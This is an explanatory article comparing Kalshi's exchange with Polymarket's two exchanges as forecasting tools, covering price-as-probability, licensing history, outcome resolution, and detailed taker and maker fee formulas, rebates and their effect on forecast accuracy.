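# Kalshi and Polymarket as forecasting tools: fees, users, revenue and valuations compared

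## How a traded contract yields a forecast, and who the two companies are

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event, such as an election, a football game or a central bank's next interest rate decision. A contract is worth more when the event is more likely, so its price can be read as a forecast, and news outlets quote these prices much as they quote polls. The two largest prediction markets are run by Kalshi and Polymarket, both American companies. Kalshi has one exchange, supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US federal derivatives regulator. Polymarket has two exchanges. Its international exchange has run on a blockchain since 2020 and formally bars Americans. Polymarket US, which operates under CFTC rules, took its first trades in October 2025. Polymarket's two exchanges have different customers,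 rules and fees, so a figure for "Polymarket" is hard to interpret without knowing which exchange it covers.

### From price to probability

Users of Kalshi and Polymarket trade event contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) gives the example of contracts on the US presidential election, which traded near 62 cents on the evening of 5 November 2024. Someone who buys a Yes share at 62 cents gains 38 cents if the event happens and loses the 62 cents if it does not. A No share costs about 38 cents and pays $1 if the event does not happen. Exactly one of the two will pay, so a Yes and a No together are worth $1.

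Suppose a trader thinks the chance of a Yes is 70%. Each Yes share is then worth 70 cents to them on average, so buying at 62 cents brings an expected gain of 8 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 50% values a No share at 50 cents and can buy it for 38 cents. Leaving fees aside, traders have a reason to buy Yes if their estimate is above the price and No if it is below. Buying on one side moves the price until the two sides balance, which is why people read 62 cents as "about 62%".

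As Le notes, the economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that a contract's price need not equal the traders' average belief. Suppose 100 traders have $100 each, and each spends it all on whichever side they think is underpriced. If 62 of them think the chance is 65% and 38 think it is 10%, the average belief is 44%. But the market balances at 62 cents, where the first group's $6,200 buys 10,000 Yes shares and the second group's $3,800 buys 10,000 No shares. If traders with the same beliefs and budgets instead bet more cautiously, each staking the share of their money that makes it grow fastest in the long run (the Kelly rule), the price equals the average belief, 44 cents.

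So theory gives a reason to expect the price to carry information, but it doesn't guarantee that a price of 62 cents means a 62% chance. Testing that requires records of many contracts, because a single election can't settle it either way. In Le's wording of the standard test, a market is well calibrated if contracts that trade at 62 cents turn out Yes about 62% of the time.

### Makers, takers and the spread

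Traders, not the companies, set these prices through an order book, which lists all open offers to buy and sell. An offer to buy is called a bid, and an offer to sell is called an ask. If the highest bid for a Yes share is 61 cents and the lowest ask is 63 cents, the bid-ask spread is 2 cents. A trader who leaves an order waiting in the book is a maker, and one who accepts a waiting order is a taker. In this example, a taker can buy immediately at 63 cents or sell immediately at 61 cents. The taker gives up the spread in exchange for speed, while the maker hopes to earn it by waiting.

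Trading can begin before any shares exist. In an example from Polymarket's documentation, one trader in a new market bids 60 cents for Yes and another bids 40 cents for No. The exchange uses their combined $1 to create one Yes share and one No share, and gives each trader the share they bid for. Likewise, a bid of 61 cents for Yes is also an offer to supply No at 39 cents.

Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, so a market with a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 shows 37%, although nobody has offered to trade at 37 cents. If the spread is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the last traded price instead, which may be old if the contract rarely trades. Anyone quoting an obscure contract as a forecast would do well to check the order book as well as the displayed figure.

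Unlike an exchange, a bookmaker sets the odds and takes the other side of the bet. In a standard American point-spread bet, the customer risks $110 to win $100, whichever team they pick. Each side then has an implied probability of 52.4%, and the two add up to 104.8%. The extra 4.8 points are the bookmaker's margin. In the order book above, a taker who buys both sides pays 63 cents for Yes and 39 cents for No, or $1.02 for a guaranteed $1. The extra 2 cents are also a margin, but they go to the makers. The exchange holds the dollar for whichever customer wins and has no stake in who that is. It makes its money from fees. Polymarket US says "we take a small fee on each transaction."

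The difference matters for forecasting mostly because it affects who gets to bet. A bookmaker loses money to well-informed customers and often limits their stakes. An exchange collects its fee from every trader, informed or not, so it has no such reason to turn away the people whose trades would correct a wrong price. It also has no direct reason to prefer accurate forecasts to heavy trading.

### Two routes to a licence

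Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara founded Kalshi in 2018 and sought regulatory approval before opening it. The CFTC's *Order of Designation* cites submissions from 30 December 2019 to 17 September 2020. The regulator signed the order on 3 November 2020. The next day, the CFTC (2020) announced that KalshiEX LLC was a designated contract market, the status that allows an American exchange to list derivatives for the general public. Kalshi presented itself as "the first regulated financial exchange dedicated to trading event contracts", not as a forecasting tool, and Mansour spoke of letting investors hedge everyday risks. The earliest Kalshi trade in Le's data dates from 1 July 2021.

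Kalshi's original licence barred brokers from bringing customers to the exchange or carrying their accounts, according to the CFTC's *Amended Order of Designation*. Kalshi asked the regulator to change this, and brokerage apps have since become one of the main ways customers reach the exchange.

Shayne Coplan started Polymarket in 2020, through a New York company called Blockratize, and dealt with the regulator only afterwards. The CFTC later recorded that Polymarket advertised itself as an "information markets platform" whose prices turn trading into "actionable insights that help people make better decisions". In January 2022 the CFTC charged the company with offering binary options (contracts with an all-or-nothing payout) without registering as an exchange (CFTC, 2022). Polymarket settled the same day, paid $1.4 million and had to wind down the markets that broke the law. Blockworks'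 *CFTC Fines Crypto Betting Service Polymarket $1.4 Million* (2022) partly attributed the size of the fine to the company's cooperation. Polymarket then continued to operate offshore, closed to Americans.

Polymarket returned to the US by buying a licensed exchange. The CFTC had designated a small exchange, QCX LLC, on 9 July 2025. Twelve days later, Polymarket (2025) announced that it had bought QCX's parent and a clearing house, together known as QCEX, for $112 million. QCX now trades as Polymarket US. Its licence initially barred brokers, as Kalshi's first licence had. The CFTC's *Amended Order of Designation* (2025), signed on 24 November, revised that restriction.

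Polymarket US opened in stages. Trade data show the first transactions in October 2025, according to O'Boyle's *Polymarket US Finally Fully Live Without Waitlist, Six Months After Test Launch* (2026). In mid-November Coplan told a conference in Miami that the exchange was "actually live and operational", as Chmiel reported in *Polymarket Onboards First US Users Since 2022 Shutdown* (2025), though only selected users could bet. On 3 December the company released an iPhone app to people on a waitlist, starting with sports markets, according to Kirui's *Polymarket Rolls Out U.S. App After CFTC Green Light* (2025). O'Boyle reported the end of the waitlist on 12 May 2026, the nearest thing to a full launch date, though people could still trade only through the iPhone app. Figures for Polymarket US from before May 2026 therefore describe an exchange that most Americans could not freely join.

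In April 2026 Polymarket was discussing with CFTC officials whether Americans might return to its larger exchange as well, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Seeks CFTC Blessing to Bring Main Exchange Back to US* (2026).

### Money, names and borders

Customers of Kalshi and Polymarket US trade in dollars, though Kalshi lets customers outside the United States deposit cryptocurrency. Customers of Polymarket's international exchange trade in pUSD, a token on the Polygon blockchain. Polymarket says each pUSD is backed by one USDC, a widely used token pegged to the dollar, and that the program that issues pUSD enforces this backing. An operator matches orders on ordinary servers, and the blockchain records the resulting exchange of tokens.

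The exchanges differ more in how they handle traders' identities. Kalshi's *Signing Up as an Individual* requires customers to be at least 18 and cites federal rules that oblige the exchange to verify their identities. The public can see trades on Kalshi but not which accounts made them. Polymarket's international exchange lets people trade under pseudonyms through blockchain wallets. Anyone can follow every trade a wallet makes, but outsiders cannot tell who owns it or whether the same person owns several.

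That affects trading on inside information. In one example in Polymarket US's *Market Integrity*, a political candidate urges a friend to buy Yes on the candidate's own withdrawal, and the friend is not allowed to trade. Such a rule is easier to enforce against a named account. *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (Sweet, 2026) reports that 50 new accounts on the international exchange placed substantial bets on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran in the hours and minutes before President Trump announced one. Pseudonyms do not fully protect traders, however. US prosecutors indicted an army sergeant over bets on the same exchange about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Trades by insiders may make the price a more accurate forecast, but they drive away the people who lose to them.

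Kalshi accepts customers from the United States and many other countries, subject to a check of residence. A few US states are exceptions. As of 28 April 2026, InGame (2026) listed Nevada as restricted and Massachusetts as about to lose sports contracts, pending an appeal. Polymarket's international exchange has a list of restricted places, which includes the United States and the United Kingdom. It rejects every order from countries under US sanctions. In a second group of places, customers may close existing positions but not open new ones. In Japan and the Netherlands, the restriction applies only to the website, so customers can still trade through software.

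These blocks rely on internet addresses, which a virtual private network disguises. According to O'Boyle, many Americans appear to use one to trade on the international exchange. Their number is unknown, so any count of Polymarket's users by country is unreliable.

### Who decides what happened

A contract pays only after someone has declared the outcome, and the three exchanges do this in different ways.

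Kalshi itself decides the outcome of its contracts. Each contract's terms name a source, such as a sports league, the Associated Press or the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A ruling usually takes anywhere from one hour to more than twelve, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. In unclear cases, an Outcome Review Committee drawn from the company's board makes a binding decision. A trader who disagrees can complain but has no formal appeal, according to Shepstone's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* (2026). In January 2026, Kalshi misgraded several markets on how many games American football teams would win. Customers who had correctly bet that the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10.5 games at first got back only their stakes. Kalshi paid them in full after the story spread on social media.

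Polymarket US also leaves the decision to its own staff. The international exchange hands it to outsiders, by way of a system called UMA:

1. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750.
2. Others have two hours to dispute it by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market pays out.
3. A dispute leads to a second proposal. If someone disputes that too, holders of the UMA token vote, after a day or two of debate.

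Polymarket estimates that a contested case takes four to six days in total. Short-term markets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall settle automatically from a price feed, without this procedure. According to Shepstone, roughly 98.5% of markets settle without a vote.

The system's weakness is that votes are weighted by tokens held. Shepstone calculates that in early 2026 a majority of UMA tokens would have cost about $22 million, while customers had about $330 million on the exchange. That comparison overstates how easy a takeover would be, because buying half of all tokens would drive up their price and a dishonest ruling would ruin their value. But a holder can sway a vote with less than half of the tokens. In March 2025, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States, one holder cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, an estimated quarter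 of the vote. The market paid out on Yes although no deal had been confirmed, and Polymarket gave no refunds. Polymarket also has considerable influence over rulings, because it issues clarifications of its own rules and, by one analysis, UMA voters have never overruled one.

One dispute that went to a token vote was about Polymarket itself. Traders had staked more than $59 million on whether the company would launch its US exchange before the end of 2025. When it let in a few testers that autumn, traders disagreed over whether the exchange was "live", according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).

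Two exchanges can also settle the same event differently. Both had markets on who would perform at the halftime show of the Super Bowl in February 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe, the rapper Cardi B danced on stage and mouthed lyrics, but had no microphone and did not audibly sing. Polymarket ruled that she had performed and paid Yes holders in full. Kalshi's rules excluded people who only danced, and the company found the case too unclear to decide, so it used a rule that lets it settle at the last traded price. Yes holders received 26 cents per contract and No holders 74. A month later, Kalshi added a similar rule for deaths to its rulebook, after it had halted a market linked to Iran that had drawn $21.7 million in trading, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

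Strictly speaking, a price is the probability that the exchange will pay under its own wording of the contract, which can differ from the probability that the event will happen. The difference is negligible for the winner of an election, but when a contract depends on a word like "invasion", "deal" or "performance", traders may be betting mostly on how the exchange will interpret it. A contract that settles at 26 cents also has no outcome to compare the forecast with, so studies of accuracy leave it out. Such cases are few. In Le's data, 98.6% of the Kalshi contracts past their closing date had a definite Yes or No.

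### Other venues

Many apps that offer event contracts send their customers' orders to another company's exchange, which settles the contracts. According to Shepstone's list, as of April 2026 the brokerage Robinhood, the crypto exchange Coinbase and the fantasy-sports companies PrizePicks and Sleeper all used Kalshi. FanDuel Predicts and DraftKings Predictions, owned by the two big American sportsbooks, used the Chicago futures exchange CME Group, and Fanatics Markets used an exchange owned by Crypto.com. Robinhood also has its own exchange, Rothera, so it doesn't have to keep sending orders to Kalshi. ForecastEx, an offshoot of the brokerage Interactive Brokers, combines an exchange and a clearing house under one rulebook, which it filed with the CFTC (ForecastEx, 2024). PredictIt, which grew out of a university research project, is an older and much smaller market devoted to politics. Two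 other well-known forecasting sites don't use real stakes. Manifold users trade with play money, while Metaculus users state probabilities without trading, and the site combines their answers and scores each user once the result is known.

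## What the published fee schedules charge

Kalshi and both of Polymarket's exchanges now calculate trading fees with the same formula, which Kalshi has used since it opened, but they use different rates. Kalshi has never changed its main rate. Polymarket introduced fees on most of its markets in the first three months of 2026 and has changed its rates several times since, so a fee comparison even six months old is probably wrong.

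### Kalshi's taker fee

A taker who trades C contracts on Kalshi at a price of P dollars pays

fee = 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P)

and Kalshi rounds the result up to the next cent. For 100 contracts at 50 cents, that is 0.07 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.5, or $1.75. At 90 cents the fee is 63 cents, and at 10 cents it is also 63 cents, because P × (1 − P) has the same value at both prices.

The fee in dollars is largest at 50 cents, but a buyer will usually care more about the fee as a share of the stake, the money paid for the contracts. The stake is C × P, so the share is 0.07 × (1 − P), which is 6.3% at 10 cents, 3.5% at 50 cents and 0.7% at 90 cents. A buyer at 10 cents therefore pays nine times as large a share as an equally convinced buyer at 90 cents. InGame (2026), which compares fees across American venues, praises the curve because it "rewards conviction", but the curve does this only for conviction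 about favourites.

If prices are accurate, Kalshi's fee equals the average charge from taking 7% of each winner's profit. A buyer at price P makes a profit of 1 − P if the event happens, which has probability P. A 7% charge on that profit would therefore average 0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract, which is exactly the current fee. Kalshi collects this fee in advance, from the eventual losers as well as the winners.

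Rounding makes very small orders expensive. The fee on a single 10-cent contract is 0.63 cents by the formula but is rounded up to a full cent, or 10% of the stake.

Kalshi charges nothing at settlement, so a buyer who holds a contract to the end pays only one fee. A buyer who sells early to a waiting bid pays a second taker fee, calculated at the selling price. The main exception to the 0.07 rate is markets on the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 share indices, for which InGame reports a rate of 0.035.

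### Why Kalshi dropped its flat maker fee

Makers pay nothing on most Kalshi markets. Kalshi charges them only where it expects many people to post orders despite the fee. *Kalshi’s Latest Fee Change May Mean Higher Costs For Sports Traders* (O'Boyle, 2025) lists these markets in July 2025 as those on NFL, NBA and NHL games, the golf and tennis majors, and some economic questions. In these markets the maker pays 0.0175 × C × P × (1 − P), also rounded up, which is a quarter of the taker fee.

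Until the end of June 2025, the maker fee was a flat 0.25 cents per contract at any price, which is 0.5% of the stake at 50 cents but 25% at 1 cent. That month, the professional bettor Rufus Peabody placed $1,000 of maker orders at 2 cents on the golfer Tommy Fleetwood to win a tournament. *Prediction Market Fees* (Shepstone, 2026) reports that he paid 12.52% of his stake in fees on average, and 50% on some fills. The paper attributes this to rounding, because Kalshi rounded the fee of 0.25 cents up to 1 cent when a taker accepted just one of his contracts. Rounding explains the 50% fills but hardly affects the average, because the flat fee alone is 12.5% of a 2-cent stake.

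Kalshi told users about the new formula on 26 June 2025 and applied it from 1 July. It did not explain the change to O'Boyle, but the new formula removes the distortion that Peabody had complained about. On a 2-cent contract, the maker fee before rounding fell from 12.5% of the stake to 1.7%. The new fee is lower than the old one on contracts priced below about 17 cents or above about 83 cents, and higher in between. At 50 cents, it rose by 75%, from 0.25 cents to 0.44 cents per contract.

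O'Boyle applied both formulas to more than 11 million trades from late February to early July 2025. Total fees barely changed, from $3.03 million to $3.06 million. Fees rose by about 6.5% on sports markets, and by 15% on NBA, NHL and NFL markets, where prices tend to stay closer to 50 cents. Fees on other subjects fell, partly because many of those trades were about interest rate decisions that were already widely expected. These totals are based on every maker paying the published fee, but the large trading firms have their own terms.

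Kalshi's newest maker fee is on combos, which are contracts that pay only if several outcomes all happen. Sportsbooks call them parlays. Tupikova (2026) reported in *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* that makers could quote prices on combos for free until 21 August 2026, when Kalshi began charging them half the taker rate, rather than the quarter it usually charges makers. Combos of unrelated outcomes in NFL games remain free for makers.

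The exemption relates to how hard a combo is to price. If two outcomes are independent and each has a 50% chance, the combo has a 25% chance. If the outcomes tend to happen together, as when a quarterback throws for many yards and his team wins, the true chance is higher, and a maker who just multiplies the two chances will sell the combo too cheaply. Tupikova, an outsider, plausibly interprets the exemption as an attempt to attract makers to the safest combos just before the football season, while Kalshi earns more from the difficult ones.

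### Polymarket's international exchange begins to charge

Trading on Polymarket's international exchange was free until January 2026. That month, Polymarket (2026) told users that it collected fees only on 15-minute crypto markets, and it now lists no withdrawal fee of its own. Polymarket's documents therefore don't support the 2% charge on profits at withdrawal that Shepstone lists and includes in her cost comparisons.

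In a 15-minute crypto market, people bet on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall over that period. That price can move on large crypto exchanges a moment before makers on Polymarket update their orders, so fast software can accept the outdated orders at little risk. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*, this was most common when the odds were near 50%. Polymarket set its highest fee at those odds to make the strategy unprofitable.

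Polymarket's published table lists a peak fee of 1.56%, or 78 cents on 100 contracts costing $50 in total. Finance Magnates gives the peak as about 3.15% of a 50-cent contract, but Polymarket's table is the better authority. The table's percentages fit a steeper curve than Kalshi's, with the fee equal to 0.25 × (P × (1 − P))² of the stake, where P is the contract price in dollars. The fee on 100 contracts at 10 cents is therefore only 2 cents. Polymarket gave makers all of the fees from 9 to 11 January and 20% of them in the following week.

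Polymarket's *Changelog* records the next steps:

- On 12 February, Polymarket launched 5-minute crypto markets with the same fee.
- On 18 February, it added college basketball and Serie A, the top Italian football league.
- From 6 March, new crypto markets of every length carried fees.
- On 30 March, fees reached finance, politics, economics, culture, weather, technology and most other subjects. Markets on geopolitics and world events stayed free.

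Before that last step, *Polymarket Fee Rollout* (pineanalytics, 2026) found no fall in trading on the sports markets that already had fees. The finding covered only a few weeks of data on two competitions, but it may have reassured Polymarket.

The fees of 30 March followed Kalshi's formula, with a different rate for each category. News reports usually quoted the peak fees, which Prediction Hunt's *Polymarket Fees 2026* (2026) lists as 1.80% for crypto, 1.00% for politics and 0.75% for sports. These are percentages of face value, the full $1 that a contract can pay. The fee on a 50-cent crypto contract was 1.8 cents, or 3.6% of the stake. Prediction Hunt pointed out that the fee rises towards 7.2% of the stake for very cheap contracts.

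Polymarket then cut its crypto rate from 0.072 to 0.07. Its documentation still listed sports at 0.03 after that cut, but a later version, *Fees*, listed it at 0.05. Polymarket later added a rate of 0.05 for combos, whatever their component bets are about. By November 2026, it was charging 0.07 for crypto, 0.05 for sports, economics, culture and weather, and 0.04 for politics, finance, technology and "mentions", which are bets on whether someone will say a particular word.

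### The rules since 20 November 2026

Late on 20 November 2026, Polymarket replaced those rates with just two, apart from the free category:

- 0.05 for sports, elections, finance, technology, combos, the 5-minute and 15-minute Bitcoin markets, and anything without a category of its own.
- 0.01 for all other crypto markets, politics apart from elections and geopolitics, economics, culture, weather and mentions.

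Polymarket still charges makers no fees, and trading on its geopolitics markets is still free for everyone. The company says it does not "charge fees or profit from trading activity" on those markets.

The change made trading much cheaper in some subjects and slightly more expensive in others. Takers now pay a fifth of the earlier fee in markets on inflation or the weather, a seventh in most crypto markets, and a quarter more than before in election markets. Political questions now fall under three different rates (0.05, 0.01 or nothing), so traders have to look up the rate for each market. Polymarket calculates fees to five decimal places, so small orders avoid the rounding that Kalshi applies. The fee on one contract at 10 cents is 0.45 cents at Polymarket's 0.05 rate and a full cent under Kalshi's formula.

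### Rebates for makers and takers

Polymarket pays makers a rebate out of its taker fees, under rules that changed on 20 November. Under the earlier rules, set out in Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program*, the company put part of each market's taker fees into a daily pool: 15% for sports markets, 20% for crypto markets and 25% for most others, including political markets. It divided each pool among the market's makers with the same formula that it used for fees, so each maker got back that percentage of the fees their own orders had generated, whether they were a professional firm or someone with one small order.

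Polymarket's new rebate depends on a maker's filled orders over the past 30 days, weighted by a formula that uses the number of contracts and their price. Polymarket pays the standard rebate only to makers whose weighted total is at least $200,000. A maker in the fourth tier whose orders generate $100 in taker fees receives $15. Under the old rules, the same maker would have received $25 in a political market, and makers below the threshold, who now receive nothing, would also have received 25%. Combos earn no rebate. Polymarket can also run campaigns that replace the standard percentages.

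Polymarket (2026) also pays rebates to takers, under a programme that started on 28 May. Its seven tiers are based on a taker's "weighted volume" over the past 30 days. Each trade adds the stake multiplied by (1 − P) and by a category weight, such as 1.3 for politics or 2.3 for crypto. A taker who buys 1,000 political contracts at 40 cents stakes $400 and adds 400 × 0.6 × 1.3 = $312 of weighted volume.

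The stake times (1 − P) is C × P × (1 − P), the same expression as in the fee. At the rates in force before November, weighted volume in both politics and crypto was about 33 times the fee, so a trader's tier depended on how much they had paid in fees. In Polymarket's tier table, the lowest rebate, 3%, requires $2,000 of weighted volume, or about $61 in fees at those rates. A 32% rebate requires $1 million, or a little over $30,000 in fees, and the higher Diamond tier returns 44%. The scheduled rates are therefore the most that anyone pays, and the busiest takers pay much less.

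Rebates could tempt people to trade with themselves, which is known as wash trading. Under the rules before November, this would have lost money on ordinary markets. A Diamond-tier trader on both sides of a political trade would have recovered 25% of the fee as the maker and 44% as the taker, and lost the remaining 31%. In the three days of January when makers received the whole fee, such a trade cost nothing. Polymarket reserves the right to withhold rebates from wash traders.

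In 2026, CFTC staff issued advice on incentive programmes at the exchanges the agency supervises. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026), the regulator expects each exchange to identify what behaviour an incentive may encourage and to design its surveillance accordingly. Staff recommended reviewing trading patterns that might exploit rebates or volume thresholds.

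Polymarket also pays makers liquidity rewards for orders, even if nobody accepts them. Makers earn more for orders that are larger, closer to the midpoint and in the book more consistently, so a narrow spread in a market with these rewards partly reflects a subsidy. Polymarket offered more than $2 million in such rewards for the American college basketball tournament in March 2026. Makers in a game's main market earned a combined $60,000 per day of play, scaled to the length of the game, and an order had to stay in the book for at least 3.5 seconds to count.

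### Polymarket US

Published fees for Polymarket US differ, mostly because they describe different months. Some coverage of its launch in November 2025 reported a taker fee of 0.01% of the stake. Shepstone checked the exchange's *Trading Fee Schedule* in early 2026 and found 0.10%. At that rate, a taker who bought 1,000 contracts at 65 cents each paid a fee of 65 cents on a stake of $650. The maker received a 0.10% rebate, so the exchange kept nothing apart from rounding. Shepstone credits this launch price with pushing Kalshi to introduce rebates, terms for high-volume traders and promotional waivers.

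By March 2026, Prediction Hunt was reporting a taker fee of 0.30% and a maker rebate of 0.20%. InGame describes a different schedule, which uses Kalshi's formula with a single rate of 0.05 for all subjects, gives makers a rebate of a quarter of the fee, and temporarily refunds half the fee to takers. InGame last updated its comparison on 1 September 2026, but this passage appears to date from the spring, because it describes the refund as running "through at least April 30".

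The current rule seems to be the one in River Markets' *Polymarket US fees and offerings* (2026), which cites an exchange-wide schedule effective from 1 July 2026. Makers pay nothing. Takers pay by the same formula as on Kalshi, with these rates:

- 0.07 for crypto
- 0.05 for sports, economics, culture, weather and other subjects
- 0.04 for politics, finance, technology and mentions
- nothing for geopolitics

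These rates match, in every category, those the international exchange charged until its November change. The notice of that change covered only "Polymarket DeFi", the blockchain exchange, so the two schedules have differed since 20 November. Polymarket US charges five times as much as the international exchange for trades on economic questions and slightly less for trades on elections.

Taker fees have risen steeply since launch. A taker of 100 contracts at 50 cents paid 5 cents under the 0.10% schedule and 15 cents at 0.30%, and has paid between $1.00 and $1.75 since July, except on geopolitics. High-volume takers get part of the fee back in weekly rebates. Under Polymarket US's *Incentive Programs*, makers can also share a weekly pool for standing orders in listed contracts. The pool is divided in proportion to the money paid in their trades, subject to limits meant to prevent coordinated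 trading.

### The fee on 100 contracts

The table shows the fee for buying 100 contracts in one purchase on each exchange in early December 2026, before any rebate, if the buyer holds them until they settle. The stakes are $10, $50 and $90, and the percentages are shares of the stake.

| Exchange and type of order | At 10 cents | At 50 cents | At 90 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, taker, most markets | $0.63 (6.3%) | $1.75 (3.5%) | $0.63 (0.7%) |
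| Kalshi, taker, S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 | $0.32 (3.2%) | $0.88 (1.8%) | $0.32 (0.4%) |
| Kalshi, maker, where charged at the usual rate | $0.16 (1.6%) | $0.44 (0.9%) | $0.16 (0.2%) |
| Polymarket international, taker, sports, elections, finance | $0.45 (4.5%) | $1.25 (2.5%) | $0.45 (0.5%) |
| Polymarket international, taker, economics, weather, most crypto | $0.09 (0.9%) | $0.25 (0.5%) | $0.09 (0.1%) |
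| Polymarket US, taker, crypto | $0.63 (6.3%) | $1.75 (3.5%) | $0.63 (0.7%) |
| Polymarket US, taker, sports, economics, weather | $0.45 (4.5%) | $1.25 (2.5%) | $0.45 (0.5%) |
| Polymarket US, taker, politics, finance | $0.36 (3.6%) | $1.00 (2.0%) | $0.36 (0.4%) |
| Both Polymarket exchanges, taker, geopolitics | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Both Polymarket exchanges, maker | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whether Kalshi or Polymarket is cheaper for a taker depends on the subject and on which Polymarket exchange is used. Kalshi is the most expensive of the three exchanges in most subjects. Its fee is 40% higher than either Polymarket exchange's in sports, and seven times the international exchange's in economics. But Kalshi is the cheapest for the big share indices, and Polymarket US charges as much as Kalshi in crypto.

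### Other ways to charge

Robinhood and DraftKings charge a flat 2 cents per contract, according to InGame. The fee on 100 contracts is $2 at any price, which is 20% of the stake at 10 cents and 2.2% at 90 cents. On long shots, that is more than any formula in the table charges. FanDuel Predicts takes 2% of the payout. According to InGame, only winners pay it, but according to Shepstone, buyers pay at checkout whether they win or not. If every buyer pays, the fee is the same $2 per 100 contracts as the flat charge, but if only winners pay and prices match the actual odds, it averages 2% of the stake at every price.

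PredictIt takes 10% of the profit on each winning trade and another 5% when customers withdraw money. By the argument given earlier for Kalshi's formula, the 10% fee alone costs buyers an average of 0.10 × P × (1 − P) per contract, which is Kalshi's formula with a higher rate. ForecastEx includes its fee in the contract prices. A Yes and a No on the same question together cost $1.01 and pay $1, and the exchange keeps the extra cent. Novig, a smaller sports exchange, also uses Kalshi's formula, with rates of 0.03 for bets during a game and 0.10 for combos. It charges nothing for single bets placed in its app or on its website before the game starts.

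### Costs outside the schedule

The spread can cost more than the fee. A taker who buys at the ask pays half the spread above the midpoint price. InGame puts typical spreads at 1 to 2 cents in busy markets and 5 to 10 cents in obscure ones. With a 10-cent spread, the taker pays an extra 5 cents per contract, nearly three times Kalshi's largest fee. A geopolitics market with no fee and few traders may therefore cost more to trade than an NFL market with a fee.

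Large orders have a further cost because they use up the best offers, and the rest of the order is filled at worse prices. River Markets, which sells software for routing orders between exchanges, recorded the order books on 28 July 2026 and calculated the cost of buying 50,000 contracts. The best ask on Polymarket US was only a cent above Kalshi's, but filling the order would have pushed the price 3.62 cents above that ask. The highest taker fee on the exchange is 1.75 cents per contract. Polymarket US was by far the most expensive route, and a buyer who compared only fees would have chosen the wrong exchange. However, River Markets has a product to sell, the calculation covers one order on one day, and few customers trade 50,000 contracts at once.

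Kalshi also takes 2% of deposits made by debit card, though bank transfers are free. On a $100 deposit, that is $2, more than the fee for buying 100 contracts at 50 cents. Polymarket's international exchange charges nothing for deposits, but InGame estimates that customers who buy the necessary tokens through a service such as MoonPay or Coinbase pay that service 1% to 4.5%.

Customers who reach Kalshi through a broker pay the broker's price instead of the fee set by Kalshi's formula. Robinhood charges 2 cents per contract. InGame reports that 1 cent goes to Kalshi and 1 cent is Robinhood's commission. For 100 contracts at 10 cents each, a Robinhood customer pays $2 in fees, compared with 63 cents for a taker on Kalshi itself. For 100 contracts at 50 cents each, the Robinhood customer pays 25 cents more. Robinhood's customers also cannot leave an order waiting in the book, so they never get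 the lower maker fee. Coinbase adds a mark-up to Kalshi's fees, according to Shepstone, and PrizePicks charges between half a cent and 2 cents per contract.

Large trading firms negotiate their terms in private. Under Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program* (2024), a filing with the CFTC, such firms must keep both a bid and an ask in the book for designated contracts at specified hours, within a maximum spread and above a minimum size. In return they receive "predetermined incentives", which the public filing does not list. The programme covered all Kalshi markets and was to run from March 2024 to March 2026, with the option of an extension. Its stated purpose was to narrow spreads and make prices more efficient.

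According to O'Boyle, the firms active on Kalshi include the sports arm of Susquehanna, a large American trading company, and Kalshi Trading, the exchange's in-house market maker. Such firms get better fees than the public, on terms that neither they nor Kalshi has disclosed. Because accounts are hidden, outsiders cannot tell which trades were charged the published maker fee, so multiplying the schedule by the trading volume gives only a rough idea of what the exchange earns.

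## What fees and waiting costs do to the price as a forecast

A price works as a forecast because traders can profit by correcting it. Fees and having money tied up for months make small corrections unprofitable, so a price can stay somewhat wrong.

### The no-trade band

Suppose a contract trades at P dollars and the exchange charges takers k × P × (1 − P). A trader who thinks the probability is q, and plans to hold to settlement, can buy Yes for P plus the fee and will receive q on average. Buying Yes is worthwhile only if

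q > P + k × P × (1 − P)

A No contract costs 1 − P, carries the same fee and pays 1 − q on average, so buying No is worthwhile only if

q < P − k × P × (1 − P)

Between those limits, the trader has no reason to trade. The distance from the price to either limit, in percentage points, equals the fee per contract in cents. At Kalshi's usual rate of 0.07, the distance is 1.75 points when the price is 50 cents, so a trader whose estimate is between 48.25% and 51.75% won't trade at 50 cents. When the price is 10 cents, the distance is 0.63 points. At the 0.04 rate Polymarket US charges in politics, the distances are 1 point and 0.36 points. Where the rate is zero, as in geopolitics on both Polymarket exchanges, the fee creates no gap between the limits.

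The bid-ask spread adds to the effect of the fee. If the best bid is 49 cents and the best ask is 51, a taker on Kalshi has to think the probability is above 52.75% before buying Yes. With no fee, the threshold would be 51%. Spreads also offset some of the advantage that the fee formula gives to low-priced contracts, since *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) found much wider quoted spreads for low-probability outcomes on Polymarket.

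The band applies to takers, so it is not a hard limit on accuracy. Someone who thinks the chance is 51% can move the displayed midpoint by posting a bid at 50 cents, with no fee in most markets. The order may wait a long time, though, or fill only when someone better informed wants to sell. Traders who intend to sell before settlement face a wider band than the formula gives, because they pay the fee twice, about 3.5 cents in total on Kalshi when the price is near 50 cents.

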